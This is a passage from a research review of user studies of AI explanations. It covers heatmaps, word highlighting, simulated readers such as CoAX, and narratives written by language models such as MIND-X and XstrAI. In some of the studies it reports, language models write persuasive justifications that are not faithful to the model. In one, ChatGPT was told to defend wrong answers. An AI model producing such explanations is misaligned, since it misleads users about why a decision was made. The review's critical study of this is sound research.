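Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online. Each had two sessions of ten training cases with feedback, followed by 36 test cases without it. Those who had trained with an explanation saw it in half of the test cases. The table gives the percentage of the AI's outputs that people predicted correctly, with the accuracy of simulated CoAX readers in brackets.

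| Explanation in training | In test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Shown | 85.8 (78.9) | 94.7 (96.4) | 83.8 (80.9) |
| Importance | Shown | 80.1 (77.4) | 61.7 (64.6) | 65.4 (65.8) |
| Attribution | Hidden | 79.7 (73.4) | 56.6 (56.2) | 66.7 (68.2) |
| Importance | Hidden | 73.7 (69.3) | 58.6 (57.5) | 69.1 (68.8) |
| None | None | 68.4 (60.5) | 58.0 (55.8) | 61.3 (64.8) |

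People scored high with visible attributions largely because of leakage, since the bars nearly add up to the AI's answer. On the forest data, they scored 94.7 per cent with the bars and 56.6 per cent without them, which was no better than people who had never seen an explanation. On the other two datasets, people who had trained with explanations kept some advantage without the bars.

To compare CoAX with rival models, Rawshan and colleagues fitted it to each set of 18 test answers, choosing whichever strategy fitted best. The rivals were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. The loss in the next table shows how poorly a model predicts individual answers; a coin toss would score 0.69. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter:

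BIC = 2n · loss + p · ln n

where n is the number of answers and p the number of parameters. Lower is better for both.

| Display | Loss: CoAX | Loss: best rival | BIC: CoAX | BIC: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX has the lowest loss throughout. With the attribution display, its loss of 0.31 means that it typically gave a probability of about 0.73 to the answer the person chose, compared with 0.65 for the best rival. The published table marks CoAX's BIC for this display as the best, but two rivals have better BICs. CoAX's published BIC may be wrong, because it implies about five parameters and attribution sum has three. With three parameters, the BIC would be about 19.8 and CoAX would rank first.

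Choosing the best of several strategies for each person also gives CoAX more flexibility to fit those 18 answers. Predicting answers not used in the fitting would be a harder test. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.988 between simulated and human averages, because the simulated readers' settings were fitted to the same people.

The fitted strategies can show how people used an explanation, which accuracy scores can't. With the importance display, attribution sum was the most accurate strategy, but it fitted only 37 to 39 per cent of sessions. In another 22 to 35 per cent, people seem to have ignored the explanation. A tutorial could teach them to add up the attributions, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

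*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a related model by the same researchers that covers other explanations and a second task. In the study, 340 people used linear weights, decision-tree rules or both to predict an AI's output and to find a change that would alter it, which they found harder. Weights helped most with the wine data and rules with the mushroom data, where the link between attributes and label is less linear. CoXAM assumes that readers choose a strategy by weighing its likely accuracy against the time it takes. It fitted participants' answers better than the machine-learning models it was compared with.

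### What a simulated reader could replace

Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX for virtual experiments with 100 simulated participants per condition. In one, they varied the number of attributes from one to nine. As the number grew, accuracy fell without an explanation but rose with the attribution display. The rise assumes that people add up nine bars as well as five. The settings came from people who had seen only five, so the simulation can't show whether nine would overwhelm them. Rawshan and colleagues rightly call such results hypotheses to test on real people.

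Simulated readers could replace some early rounds of user testing. Once people have marked the important regions in a set of images, Yang and colleagues' calculation can compare any number of attribution methods on those images without new participants. Zhao and colleagues' model could narrow down the display settings worth testing, and CoAX could do the same for tables. A team would still need people for the final comparison and to mark the important regions in any new images.

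A model of this kind includes only the strategies that researchers build into it. Rawshan and colleagues identified the strategies in CoAX by listening to students, and doctors or loan officers might reason differently. They also excluded 165 online recruits, a third of the total, who failed a comprehension check, so CoAX describes people who could already read the display. It doesn't cover trust or satisfaction, and it would need to be extended to predict over-reliance.

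The studies also tested a narrow range of material. Yang and colleagues used one attribution method and a choice between two labels, and Zhao and colleagues used only Grad-CAM. CoAX starts from attributes that already have names, such as alcohol or pH. With heatmaps, readers have to turn the highlighted regions into named features themselves, so Rawshan and colleagues suggest adding a program that does this step for CoAX.

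## Highlighted words compared with written explanations

Highlighted words, like the attributes in the CoAX experiments, already have names, so a reader who sees "terrible" in red knows what the model responded to. The reader still has to work out what the word contributed and how it combined with the others. A language model can explain this in sentences, which most people prefer, but the explanation may not describe what the classifier did.

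### What a highlighted word leaves out

Displays of word scores usually use green for words that favour the predicted label and red for words that count against it, with deeper shades for larger scores.

Suppose a classifier scores restaurant reviews, with positive numbers for praise. It gives 0 to an empty review, 0 to "not", −1 to "bad" and +0.5 to "not bad". Occlusion removes one word at a time from the full phrase. The score drops by 1.5 without "not" and by 0.5 without "bad", so both words are highlighted green. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added, which gives "not" 0.75 and "bad" −0.25, so "bad" is highlighted red. Both calculations are correct, but neither display shows that "not" reversed the meaning of "bad".

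*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) gives an example in which a real language model read a passage about Genghis Khan and had to name the title he received posthumously. The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". The saliency map highlighted "posthumously declared", among other words. A reader might guess that the model had matched a word in the question with the same word in the passage, but the map doesn't show this.

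People also misjudge how strongly a display highlights a word. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that ratings of a word's importance depended partly on the length of the word and its sentence, and on how many examples the person had already rated. Two corrections to the display compensated for word length and repeated exposure. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect with sentences from Wikipedia. The effect appeared with random scores as well as SHAP values, so a more faithful attribution method would not remove it.

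### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Pafla and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers from BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The answer to each question was in a short passage.

Forty people first answered such questions and explained their answers, producing 74 sets of highlighted words and 82 written explanations. Sixty of the written explanations just copied or paraphrased the passage. Only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with a tempting alternative. For example, one question asked for the highest annual fee for day pupils at a British private school, and a participant explained that the larger figure in the passage was for boarders. Of the rest, nine defended a wrong answer and seven were poor attempts.

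People's highlights had little in common with the machine's saliency maps, which Pafla and colleagues computed with Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP adapted to language models. Among the words that people had marked, the overlap was 24 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 22 per cent for LRP, even when the person and the model were both right or both wrong. The maps were more scattered than people's highlights, so the researchers showed only the maps' 15 highest-scoring words in the next experiment.

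In that experiment, 136 new participants judged eight answers each, of which four were right and four wrong. They believed that an AI had produced all the answers and explanations. The published counts give the following accuracy:

| Questions | Shown with the answer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First set | No explanation | 79.2% |
| First set | Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| First set | LRP | 72.5% |
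| First set | Human highlights | 71.9% |
| First set | Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Second set | No explanation | 72.5% |
| Second set | Human explanations | 76.7% |
| Second set | ChatGPT explanations | 67.5% |
| Second set | Sentences from the passage | 67.5% |

No difference within either set was significant. Highlights and written explanations came with different questions, so the two halves of the table can't be compared directly. Across all groups, participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers but rejected only 52 per cent of the wrong ones.

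Participants rated human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine map, but only about as helpful as a plain highlight of the answer. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the four kinds of highlighting. Among the written explanations, participants trusted sentences from the passage more than ChatGPT's text. Whether the answer was right affected the ratings much more than the type of explanation did. Participants found explanations of right answers better, more helpful and less tiring to use.

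People who trusted the AI more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.38), and so were those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25). Pafla and colleagues see this as a dilemma, since a good explanation of a wrong answer can persuade people to accept it. That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so anyone who had noticed four mistakes had good reason to give a low rating. Being suspicious of the AI was also an advantage in this experiment because half of its answers were wrong.

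The ChatGPT condition was a demanding test of people's scepticism. ChatGPT received the passage, the question and BERT's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. It had no information about how BERT had reached the answer, so its text argued for the answer rather than explaining the model.

### MIND-X: from mental models to a narrative

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, start from how users themselves reason about a task. Their approach, MIND-X (Mental-model INtegrated Design for eXplainability), has six steps, which they demonstrate on fake product reviews:

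1. *Choose the model that makes the prediction.* Here ChatGPT 5.0 labelled each review genuine or fake.
2. *Find out how users think about the task.* Ten people judged reviews while thinking aloud, and the researchers grouped their comments into a list of cues.
3. *Turn the cues into a prompt.* The language model classifies the review, then gives at least two or three chains of reasoning. Each chain names a cue, how a person would perceive it, and why it influenced the classification.
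4. *Decide what the explanation should achieve.* Naveed and colleagues chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, support for decisions and persuasiveness.
5. *Adapt the explanation to its readers.* A second prompt asks for a convincing and trustworthy version in simple language for a hurried shopper. This time the language model sees the output of step 3 but not the review.
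6. *Test the result on people* against the goals from step 4.

The interviewees thought real customers write briefly and plainly and mention both strengths and weaknesses. They distrusted long reviews, contradictions, repeated recommendations and studio-quality photographs. Enthusiasm could raise or lower their trust in a review. One person took repeated words as a sign of real emotion but found too much optimism suspicious.

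In one of the test reviews, the writer praised a toy bought for a daughter at Christmas and, a few lines later, for a son's birthday. The written explanation listed this contradiction along with generic praise, odd punctuation and empty superlatives. The comparison display was the same review with words highlighted by LRP. Highlighting can colour "daughter" and "son" but can't show that the two accounts conflict. The highlighted copy was also in lower case without punctuation, so it couldn't have marked the punctuation errors.

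In the experiment, 166 online shoppers saw six reviews, each with both explanations side by side for at least two minutes. They compared the explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (narrative much better). The effect size is the mean divided by the standard deviation.

| Quality | Mean | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
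| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

All six means differ significantly from zero, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the six measures overlap. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96, so participants seem to have given one overall judgment several times. Only mental effort was fairly distinct. The "decision support" rating shows only that participants felt helped, since the experiment didn't measure their decisions. ChatGPT had also classified all the test reviews correctly, so no participant saw a persuasive narrative for a wrong label.

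In their comments, participants called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked highlighting because it was quick, some found the narratives wordy, and several wanted the two combined.

Naveed and colleagues caution that the result depends on the task and does not show that narratives are better in general. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words are of little help, and people judge by tone, balance and consistency. Highlighting should work better when particular words indicate the label, as in sorting reviews into positive and negative. For example, highlighting the word "Posting" was enough to expose the shortcut in the classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The caution is reasonable but untested, because the study didn't include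 a task of that kind.

### Turning attribution scores into prose

MIND-X narratives don't use attribution scores. Other frameworks have a language model write narratives from these scores, though so far mostly for tabular data rather than text.

*Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) used data from wearable sensors. An algorithm had sorted hourly records into "positive" and "negative" well-being, and LIME identified which measurements, such as step count, had determined the label. The language model, Llama 3, received a few example records with their LIME scores. It had no LIME explanation to rewrite for a new record, so it imitated LIME by producing its own list of scores for experts, and it wrote a paragraph for lay readers.

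Fifty-six people rated the paragraph and a LIME chart on a scale from −3 to 3. The main measure, pragmatic quality, combines clarity, ease, efficiency and supportiveness.

| How people saw the explanations | LIME chart | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups (25 and 31 people) | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Side by side (all 56) | −0.16 | 1.00 |

The difference between the paragraph and the chart was significant only when participants saw them side by side, which seems to have made the paragraph look better and the chart worse. All the MIND-X ratings came from side-by-side comparisons, so they may also exaggerate what a shopper who sees only one explanation would notice. Paraschou and colleagues designed the paragraph for non-experts, but 39 of the 56 participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

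*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that fixes the attribution values before writing any text. Each case gets an ExplanationCard, a file with the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP values and rules about what the text may claim. Three language-model agents work from this card. The Framer plans the explanation for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist. The Narrator writes it, and the Reviewer checks it and can send it back at most twice.

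The cases came from two medical datasets, one on diabetes and one on stroke. Data scientists got the longest texts, at 232 words on average, while patients got 162 words in simpler language without raw values. Three other language models ranked the texts against those of rival systems. They placed XstrAI first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, where a single prompt asking for a text suited to that audience ranked higher. Their rankings agreed much less for the clinician texts than for the others.

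Fifteen people, five from each audience, also rated XstrAI's texts, with lay people in the role of patients. The patient group rated understandability 4.2 out of 5 but trust only 3.0, while clinicians rated them 4.7 and 4.1. Nobody rated a rival text or a plain SHAP chart, so these scores can't show whether XstrAI's texts improved on either.

### Liked without being faithful

Readers can like a fluent narrative whether or not it describes the model. This objection applies most directly to MIND-X, which is designed to produce plausible explanations by building them from cues that people already find convincing. Naveed and colleagues state that their prompt is not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. They consider faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision, and did not measure it. They recognise the danger of persuasive but unfounded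 explanations, and recommend that future evaluations test whether an explanation fits the model as well as whether it helps the reader.

The cues can also be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, but learned during the session that this isn't always so. An explanation that cites a review's length could reinforce the same mistake in other shoppers.

Paraschou and colleagues checked their scores against LIME by comparing the language model's ranking of the features with LIME's for 20 records. With no examples to imitate, Llama 3 produced a ranking unrelated to LIME's, with a rank correlation of 0.01. With several examples, it imitated LIME well, and the correlation rose to 0.92. However, this test covered only the list of scores for experts. The researchers compared the lay paragraph with that list informally, in a few cases. In their sample paragraph,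 low activity "may be contributing to their negative well-being", which presents a reason for the label as a possible cause of the person's condition. Participants in EUCA's diabetes task made the same mistake with attribution bars.

XstrAI has the most thorough check. The Reviewer looks for invented facts, reversed directions, causal claims and medical advice. In one stroke case, it rejected a patient text that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. Musicco and colleagues then measured how well the finished texts agreed with the SHAP values, using a separate language model to extract the claims:

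| Text | Direction of features correct | Order of features correct |
|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 100% | 98.9% |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 100% | 98.8% |
| XstrAI, patient | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Single prompt, patient | 99.1–99.2% | 89.1–96.1% |

The patient texts agreed least with SHAP, less than texts from a single prompt without a Reviewer. Some of the gap may come from vague wording that the extractor couldn't interpret. XstrAI also deliberately changes the order, putting features that patients can influence, such as body mass index, ahead of those they can't, such as age. That may be kinder and more useful, but it can mislead patients about which features most affected the model's output. The language-model judges still ranked these texts first for patients, so a high ranking from them didn't guarantee agreement with SHAP.

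Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers should study explanations as exchanges in which people interrupt, ask again and need a different approach if the first one fails. They describe a tutoring program that gives a student the same correct explanation three times without identifying what she has misunderstood. In another example, a travel assistant justifies a destination by recalling that the user has a child and likes the outdoors. The user is satisfied, but can't tell whether these facts shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Asking a follow-up question may only produce another explanation that the user can't verify.

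Mathur and Desai present scenarios rather than an experiment. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) cite an existing system, TalkToModel, and report that it improved people's performance on tasks. Because TalkToModel answers questions by querying the underlying model and its data, its answers have a firmer basis than those a language model draws from the earlier conversation, but users have to know what to ask.

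### What caused the preference?

An experiment that tests whether people prefer sentences to highlighting should express the same information in both forms. Most comparisons between the two have changed more than the format. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) shows how to change only the format, though it compares charts. It presented the same loan recommendations in six kinds of display and kept the order of the features and their contributions identical.

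*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) presented the same word-level scores as a heatmap, as sentences filled in from templates, and as free text written by GPT-3.5. People rated GPT-3.5's text highest by far, but it misreported numbers. It also added associations and common-sense reasoning, so the high ratings may have been for this extra content. The template sentences were faithful by design but less helpful, and did less for simulatability (how well people can predict the model's output).

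| Comparison | What changed besides the format |
|---|---|
| MIND-X: narrative and highlighting | The classifier, the reasons given and the amount of information |
| Pafla and colleagues: ChatGPT and saliency maps | The questions, and whether the explanation used the model at all |
| Paraschou and colleagues: paragraph and LIME chart | The scores, which the language model estimated for itself |
| *Saliency Map Verbalization*: GPT-3.5 and heatmap | Added associations and errors in the numbers |

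The first three comparisons can't isolate the cause of a preference. MIND-X users might have liked the narratives because they were written in sentences, used familiar cues or pointed out contradictions that LRP could not show. A better test would give two groups the same MIND-X reasons, written as a narrative for one group and as short notes attached to the relevant words for the other.

Truss and colleagues kept the original visualisations and added a commentary by a language model. Their 128 participants judged seven scenarios with explanations such as SHAP charts and saliency maps, with and without the commentary. On five-point scales, the commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such explanations gained most. A change of classifier can't explain these gains, but the commentary also drew on background information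 about each scenario, which may have contributed to them. Participants rated their own understanding, which the experiment did not test.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) measured performance, but with language models in place of readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values behind forecasts of a household's electricity use into written narratives, then served as judges in five tasks. In the first, they estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's test results, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the narrative. The narratives didn't improve accuracy in any of the tasks, and when the input data were abnormal, they made the judges less likely to flag an unreliable forecast.

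Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives raised the judges' confidence, and that text without useful content had the same effect. In the first task, however, adding the narrative to the SHAP values and test results raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant. Human readers may react differently from these judges, although Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. An experiment that adds a commentary to a heatmap therefore needs a control group that gets text of the same length with no information about the prediction.

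## Where the user studies agree and where they differ

Heatmaps made people about 21 percentage points better at predicting the output of a classifier that relied on snow, but made neurosurgeons less than one point better at grading tumours. The two experiments had little in common besides the use of a heatmap, so their results don't contradict each other. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) looked for the causes of such differences in 68 user studies from 52 publications.

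All 68 studies measured performance using saliency maps that a real attribution method had computed for a real image network. At least 62 per cent of the studies recruited lay people, and 57 per cent used Grad-CAM.

### Benefits, null effects and costs

Forty-seven of the studies included a condition without explanations. Müller's percentages correspond to the following counts:

- 26 studies (55.3 per cent) found a benefit from heatmaps;
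- 33 (70.2 per cent) found no effect;
- 14 (29.8 per cent) found that heatmaps made performance worse.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report a benefit in one condition and no effect in another. A study with an overall benefit and harm in a single condition counts equally towards both, so the figures show how varied the results are but not how large the effects were. Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only 52.9 per cent of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of performance. Some benefits may be due to chance, and some null effects may come from samples too small to detect a difference.

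A stricter comparison is with the AI working alone, and Müller found that people with heatmaps usually did no better than it. The neurosurgeons, for example, graded an average of 88.5 per cent of the scans correctly with the prediction and the heatmap, compared with 88 per cent for the AI alone.

Ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended version or another type of explanation. But Müller points out that researchers often run such experiments to show the advantages of a method they have just invented.

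### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Heatmaps helped more often in what Müller calls AI-focused tasks than in image-focused tasks. In AI-focused tasks, people predict an AI's output, judge its accuracy or look for its faults. In image-focused tasks, they decide something about the image itself, such as which bird it shows or whether there is a tumour. Of the studies, 54 per cent used only AI-focused tasks, 40 per cent used only image-focused tasks, and the rest used both.

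Similar instructions can still lead to different results. Colin and colleagues always asked people to predict a label, but heatmaps helped with huskies and leaves and not with foxes. Müller therefore also grouped the studies by what people had to work out:

| What people had to do | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug in the AI | Benefits, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn how the AI tells similar classes apart | Benefits |
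| Understand why the AI confuses two classes | None |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify unfamiliar or specialist images | Mostly none |
| Learn to classify images themselves, with heatmaps as feedback | Benefits |

The results in the last row suggest that heatmaps could help the Merlin users who wanted to learn about birds. Müller cites two experiments, by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in which novices practised telling similar categories apart. Those who saw heatmaps as feedback during practice did better in a later test. The heatmaps highlighted features that novices could recognise once they knew where to look.

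The evidence on finding bugs is consistent, but much of it has weak controls. Of the eight publications Müller cites, three (Ribeiro et al., Balayn et al. and Adebayo et al. 2020) had no separate group working without heatmaps. The husky experiment had one and found a large benefit. Adebayo et al. 2022 also had one, but its heatmaps lowered the median rating of a faulty classifier by only one point out of five.

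### Right and wrong predictions

In AI-focused tasks, heatmaps mostly helped when the AI was wrong. People tend to assume that an AI will get an image right if they find it easy themselves, and a heatmap that highlights an unexpected part of the image can correct that assumption. When the AI is right, the assumption already leads people to the right answer, so the heatmap adds little and may raise needless doubts.

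In image-focused tasks, Müller found benefits only when the AI was right. A heatmap directs people to useful evidence when the label is correct and to misleading evidence when it is wrong. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), heatmaps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in normal images. In older research on visual inspection, highlights also helped inspectors when the system was right and hurt their performance when it was wrong.

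A change in how readily people agree with the AI could also produce both patterns, even if they have become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a share q of the AI's predictions is right. A heatmap raises people's acceptance of right predictions by r points and their acceptance of wrong ones by w points. Their accuracy then changes by

q · r − (1 − q) · w

The same heatmap could improve users' accuracy in one study and reduce it in another, depending on how many of the labels are right. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with dog images, Extremal Perturbation maps raised acceptance of right labels by 3.9 points and of wrong labels by 9.2. Assuming that these acceptance rates don't depend on the share of right labels, accuracy would fall by about 2.7 points if half the labels were right, break even at around 70 per cent, and rise by about 2.6 points at 90 per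 cent. That share varies between experiments. Half of the predictions were wrong in HIVE, but only 3 of 25 were wrong in the glioma study.

The evidence for Müller's contrast is weaker for image-focused tasks. Besides Sayres and colleagues' study, Müller cites four publications in which people learned from a classifier that did its task well. Two of these report the leaf experiments by Colin and Fel and their colleagues, which Müller elsewhere lists as AI-focused. The boundary between the categories is also unclear, as Müller acknowledges. Nguyen and colleagues' task of accepting or rejecting a named label counts as image-focused, while HIVE's very similar agreement task counts as AI-focused.

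### Why the attribution method mattered little

Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence on performance, though the counts seem at first to conflict with this. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a heatmap, 18 found a difference in performance, nine found none, and the rest didn't compare the versions.

Many of the clearest differences between saliency methods came from tasks in which people had to recognise an object from the fragments a method had selected. The method determines what people can see in these tasks, which is not how people use heatmaps in practice. In other tasks, even deliberately bad maps often made no difference. For example, people who estimated the age of faces were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. They could already see the face, and a better map couldn't have helped with the difficult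 part, which was judging age from wrinkles.

The choice of saliency method can matter a great deal when the task depends on location. In one study that Müller reviews, Grad-CAM helped people notice that an AI relied on a flaw in the data, but people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. In another, one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, while two others made their choices worse by highlighting too many positions or too few. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment with artificial curves also needed to know which stretch of the curve the AI used, and large errors in the heatmap reduced their accuracy. Müller's conclusion is therefore mostly about the tasks researchers have chosen, and doesn't mean that a developer checking a model for shortcuts can use any method.

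### One experiment with three kinds of measure

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on subjective, objective and mathematical measures. Their 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its heatmap. They estimated what percentage of that class the network would label correctly, then said which of six more photographs it would get right.

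| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong answers about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on mathematical metrics | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

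Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to include differences of about a third of a point. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy better than users of Guided Backpropagation (by 2.2 points, p = 0.03) and LIME (by 3.2 points, p < 0.01). They also made significantly fewer mistakes about single photographs than LIME users, but the difference was only about two of the 72 photographs each person judged. Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly on either measure, with a standardised difference of 0.2 on both.

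The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that Grad-CAM helped people, only that they did better with it than with LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Some of its advantage may also come from how the maps were displayed. Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps lay over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, although the original appeared above every map.

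Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Using it for audits would be risky, because its maps of ordinary photographs failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. A method can evidently do well on popular metrics even when its maps reveal little about the model.

### Odd links between metrics and ability

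For each method, Kares and colleagues also tested whether maps with better metric scores were associated with better estimates of the network's accuracy. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but only five of those were in the expected direction. Estimates were better when deletion scores were better for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and when a larger share of attribution fell inside the box around the object for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

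Other associations were the opposite of what one would expect. The insertion metric adds pixels to a blurred image in order of their attribution and measures how fast the class probability rises. LIME maps that scored better on this metric were associated with worse estimates. With both Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better when the maps changed more in response to small changes in the image, although researchers usually consider stable maps easier to understand.

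Two of the seven unexpected results probably come from misreading the direction of the sparseness score. Kares and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of a concise map, but Quantus, the software they used, calculates sparseness as a Gini index, which rises when the attribution is concentrated on fewer pixels. This would explain why Guided Backpropagation's thin edges scored as the least concise maps and Grad-CAM's broad blobs as the most concise, the reverse of the order on their other measure of complexity. With the direction corrected, seven associations would be as expected and five would not, and Guided Backpropagation would have the best score on five metrics.

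The analysis also overstates statistical significance. Every participant saw the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values per method, however many people took part. The analysis accounted for differences between participants, but not for differences between classes other than the metric itself. If people generally expect a network to do well, their estimates will be closest for the classes it classifies most accurately, and a metric that happens to be higher for those classes will seem to predict understanding.

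### The earlier studies side by side

The next table lists the main experiments. Where a result compares two conditions, the one with heatmaps, highlighted words or attribution bars comes first.

| Study | Users | Task | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 people with technical training | Predict whether a network detects an animal | Examples without heatmaps | Accuracy, heatmaps hidden | 60.7% vs 55.1% |
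| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Online recruits | Predict the label | Examples without heatmaps | Accuracy, heatmaps hidden | 82.5% vs 61.6% (Grad-CAM) |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Online recruits | Predict the label | Examples without heatmaps | Utility (1 = no effect) | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Qi and colleagues | 68 young adults | Predict a vehicle detector | Training without heatmaps | Improvement after training | No significant difference |
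| Rawshan and colleagues, forest data | Online recruits | Predict an AI's label from a table | No explanation | Accuracy | 94.7% vs 58.0%; 56.6% with bars hidden |
| Kares and colleagues | 166 technology graduates | Estimate a network's accuracy | Other attribution methods | Average error | 18.1 points (Grad-CAM) vs 20.3 and 21.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, HIVE agreement task | Lay people | Judge unnamed predictions | Chance | Accuracy | 51–60% vs 50% |
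| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Lay people | Judge named predictions | Label and confidence only | Wrong labels accepted | 60.5% (Grad-CAM) and 67.5% (Extremal Perturbation) vs 58.3% |
| Labarta and colleagues | 455 online recruits | Judge predictions | People with and without visual impairments | Accuracy | 51.4% overall, no significant difference |
| Pafla and colleagues | 136 people | Judge a language model's answers | Answers alone | Accuracy | 80.8% and 72.5% vs 79.2% |
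| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | 200 people | Rate a classifier with a shortcut | Predictions only | Median rating out of 5 | 3 vs 4 |
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners | Find planted bugs | None | Bugs found | 3.5 on average |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | Grade brain tumours | AI's prediction without heatmap | Accuracy | 88.5% vs 87.7% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | Find abnormalities in X-rays | Reading without AI | Accuracy | 52.8% vs 52.2% |
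| Naveed and colleagues | 166 online shoppers | Compare explanations of reviews | Written narrative | Satisfaction, −2 to +2 | 1.33 in favour of the narrative |

Some of the most striking differences between the studies come from their experimental design. The 94.7 per cent with CoAX's attribution bars is mostly due to leakage. With the bars hidden, the figure was 56.6 per cent, close to the results of Alqaraawi and colleagues, whose participants also had no heatmaps during the test. People judged a language model's answers much better than HIVE's participants judged birds, but they could check the answers against the passage. The more useful comparison is with people who saw the same answers without explanations, and that difference was small.

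The comparison condition can also change the conclusion, as it would have for the neurosurgeons. The shoppers' preference for narratives doesn't conflict with any of the accuracy results, because Naveed and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

### Disagreements that remain

Two of the studies disagree on whether heatmaps increase over-reliance on AI. Nguyen et al. and Jin et al. both compared an AI's output with and without heatmaps and analysed wrong outputs separately. In Nguyen et al., heatmaps made lay people accept between 2 and 9 percentage points more of the wrong dog labels. In Jin et al., they hardly changed surgeons' decisions on scans that the AI had misjudged. Expertise may have protected the surgeons, or the order of the steps may have hidden an effect. Showing one group of doctors the prediction and heatmap together, and another group only the prediction, could help separate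 these explanations.

The studies also differ on whether metrics can predict usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared different methods and found that those with better deletion scores were no more useful to people. Kares and colleagues compared classes within each method and found that better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of their three methods. Both patterns appear in the data from Kares and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation had by far the best deletion scores but did not give the best estimates, although among its own maps, better deletion scores went with better estimates. If both patterns hold for more than 12 classes, deletion scores could help a team flag poor maps from a given method but not choose between methods.

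There is much stronger evidence that what people say about explanations differs from what they can do with them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies on all types of explanation. Explanations generally improved people's own sense of understanding, but results for objective understanding were mixed, and only about half of the studies on trust found an improvement. In the 2026 medical review, clinicians' ratings were likewise mostly positive, but the few tests of safety had mixed results.

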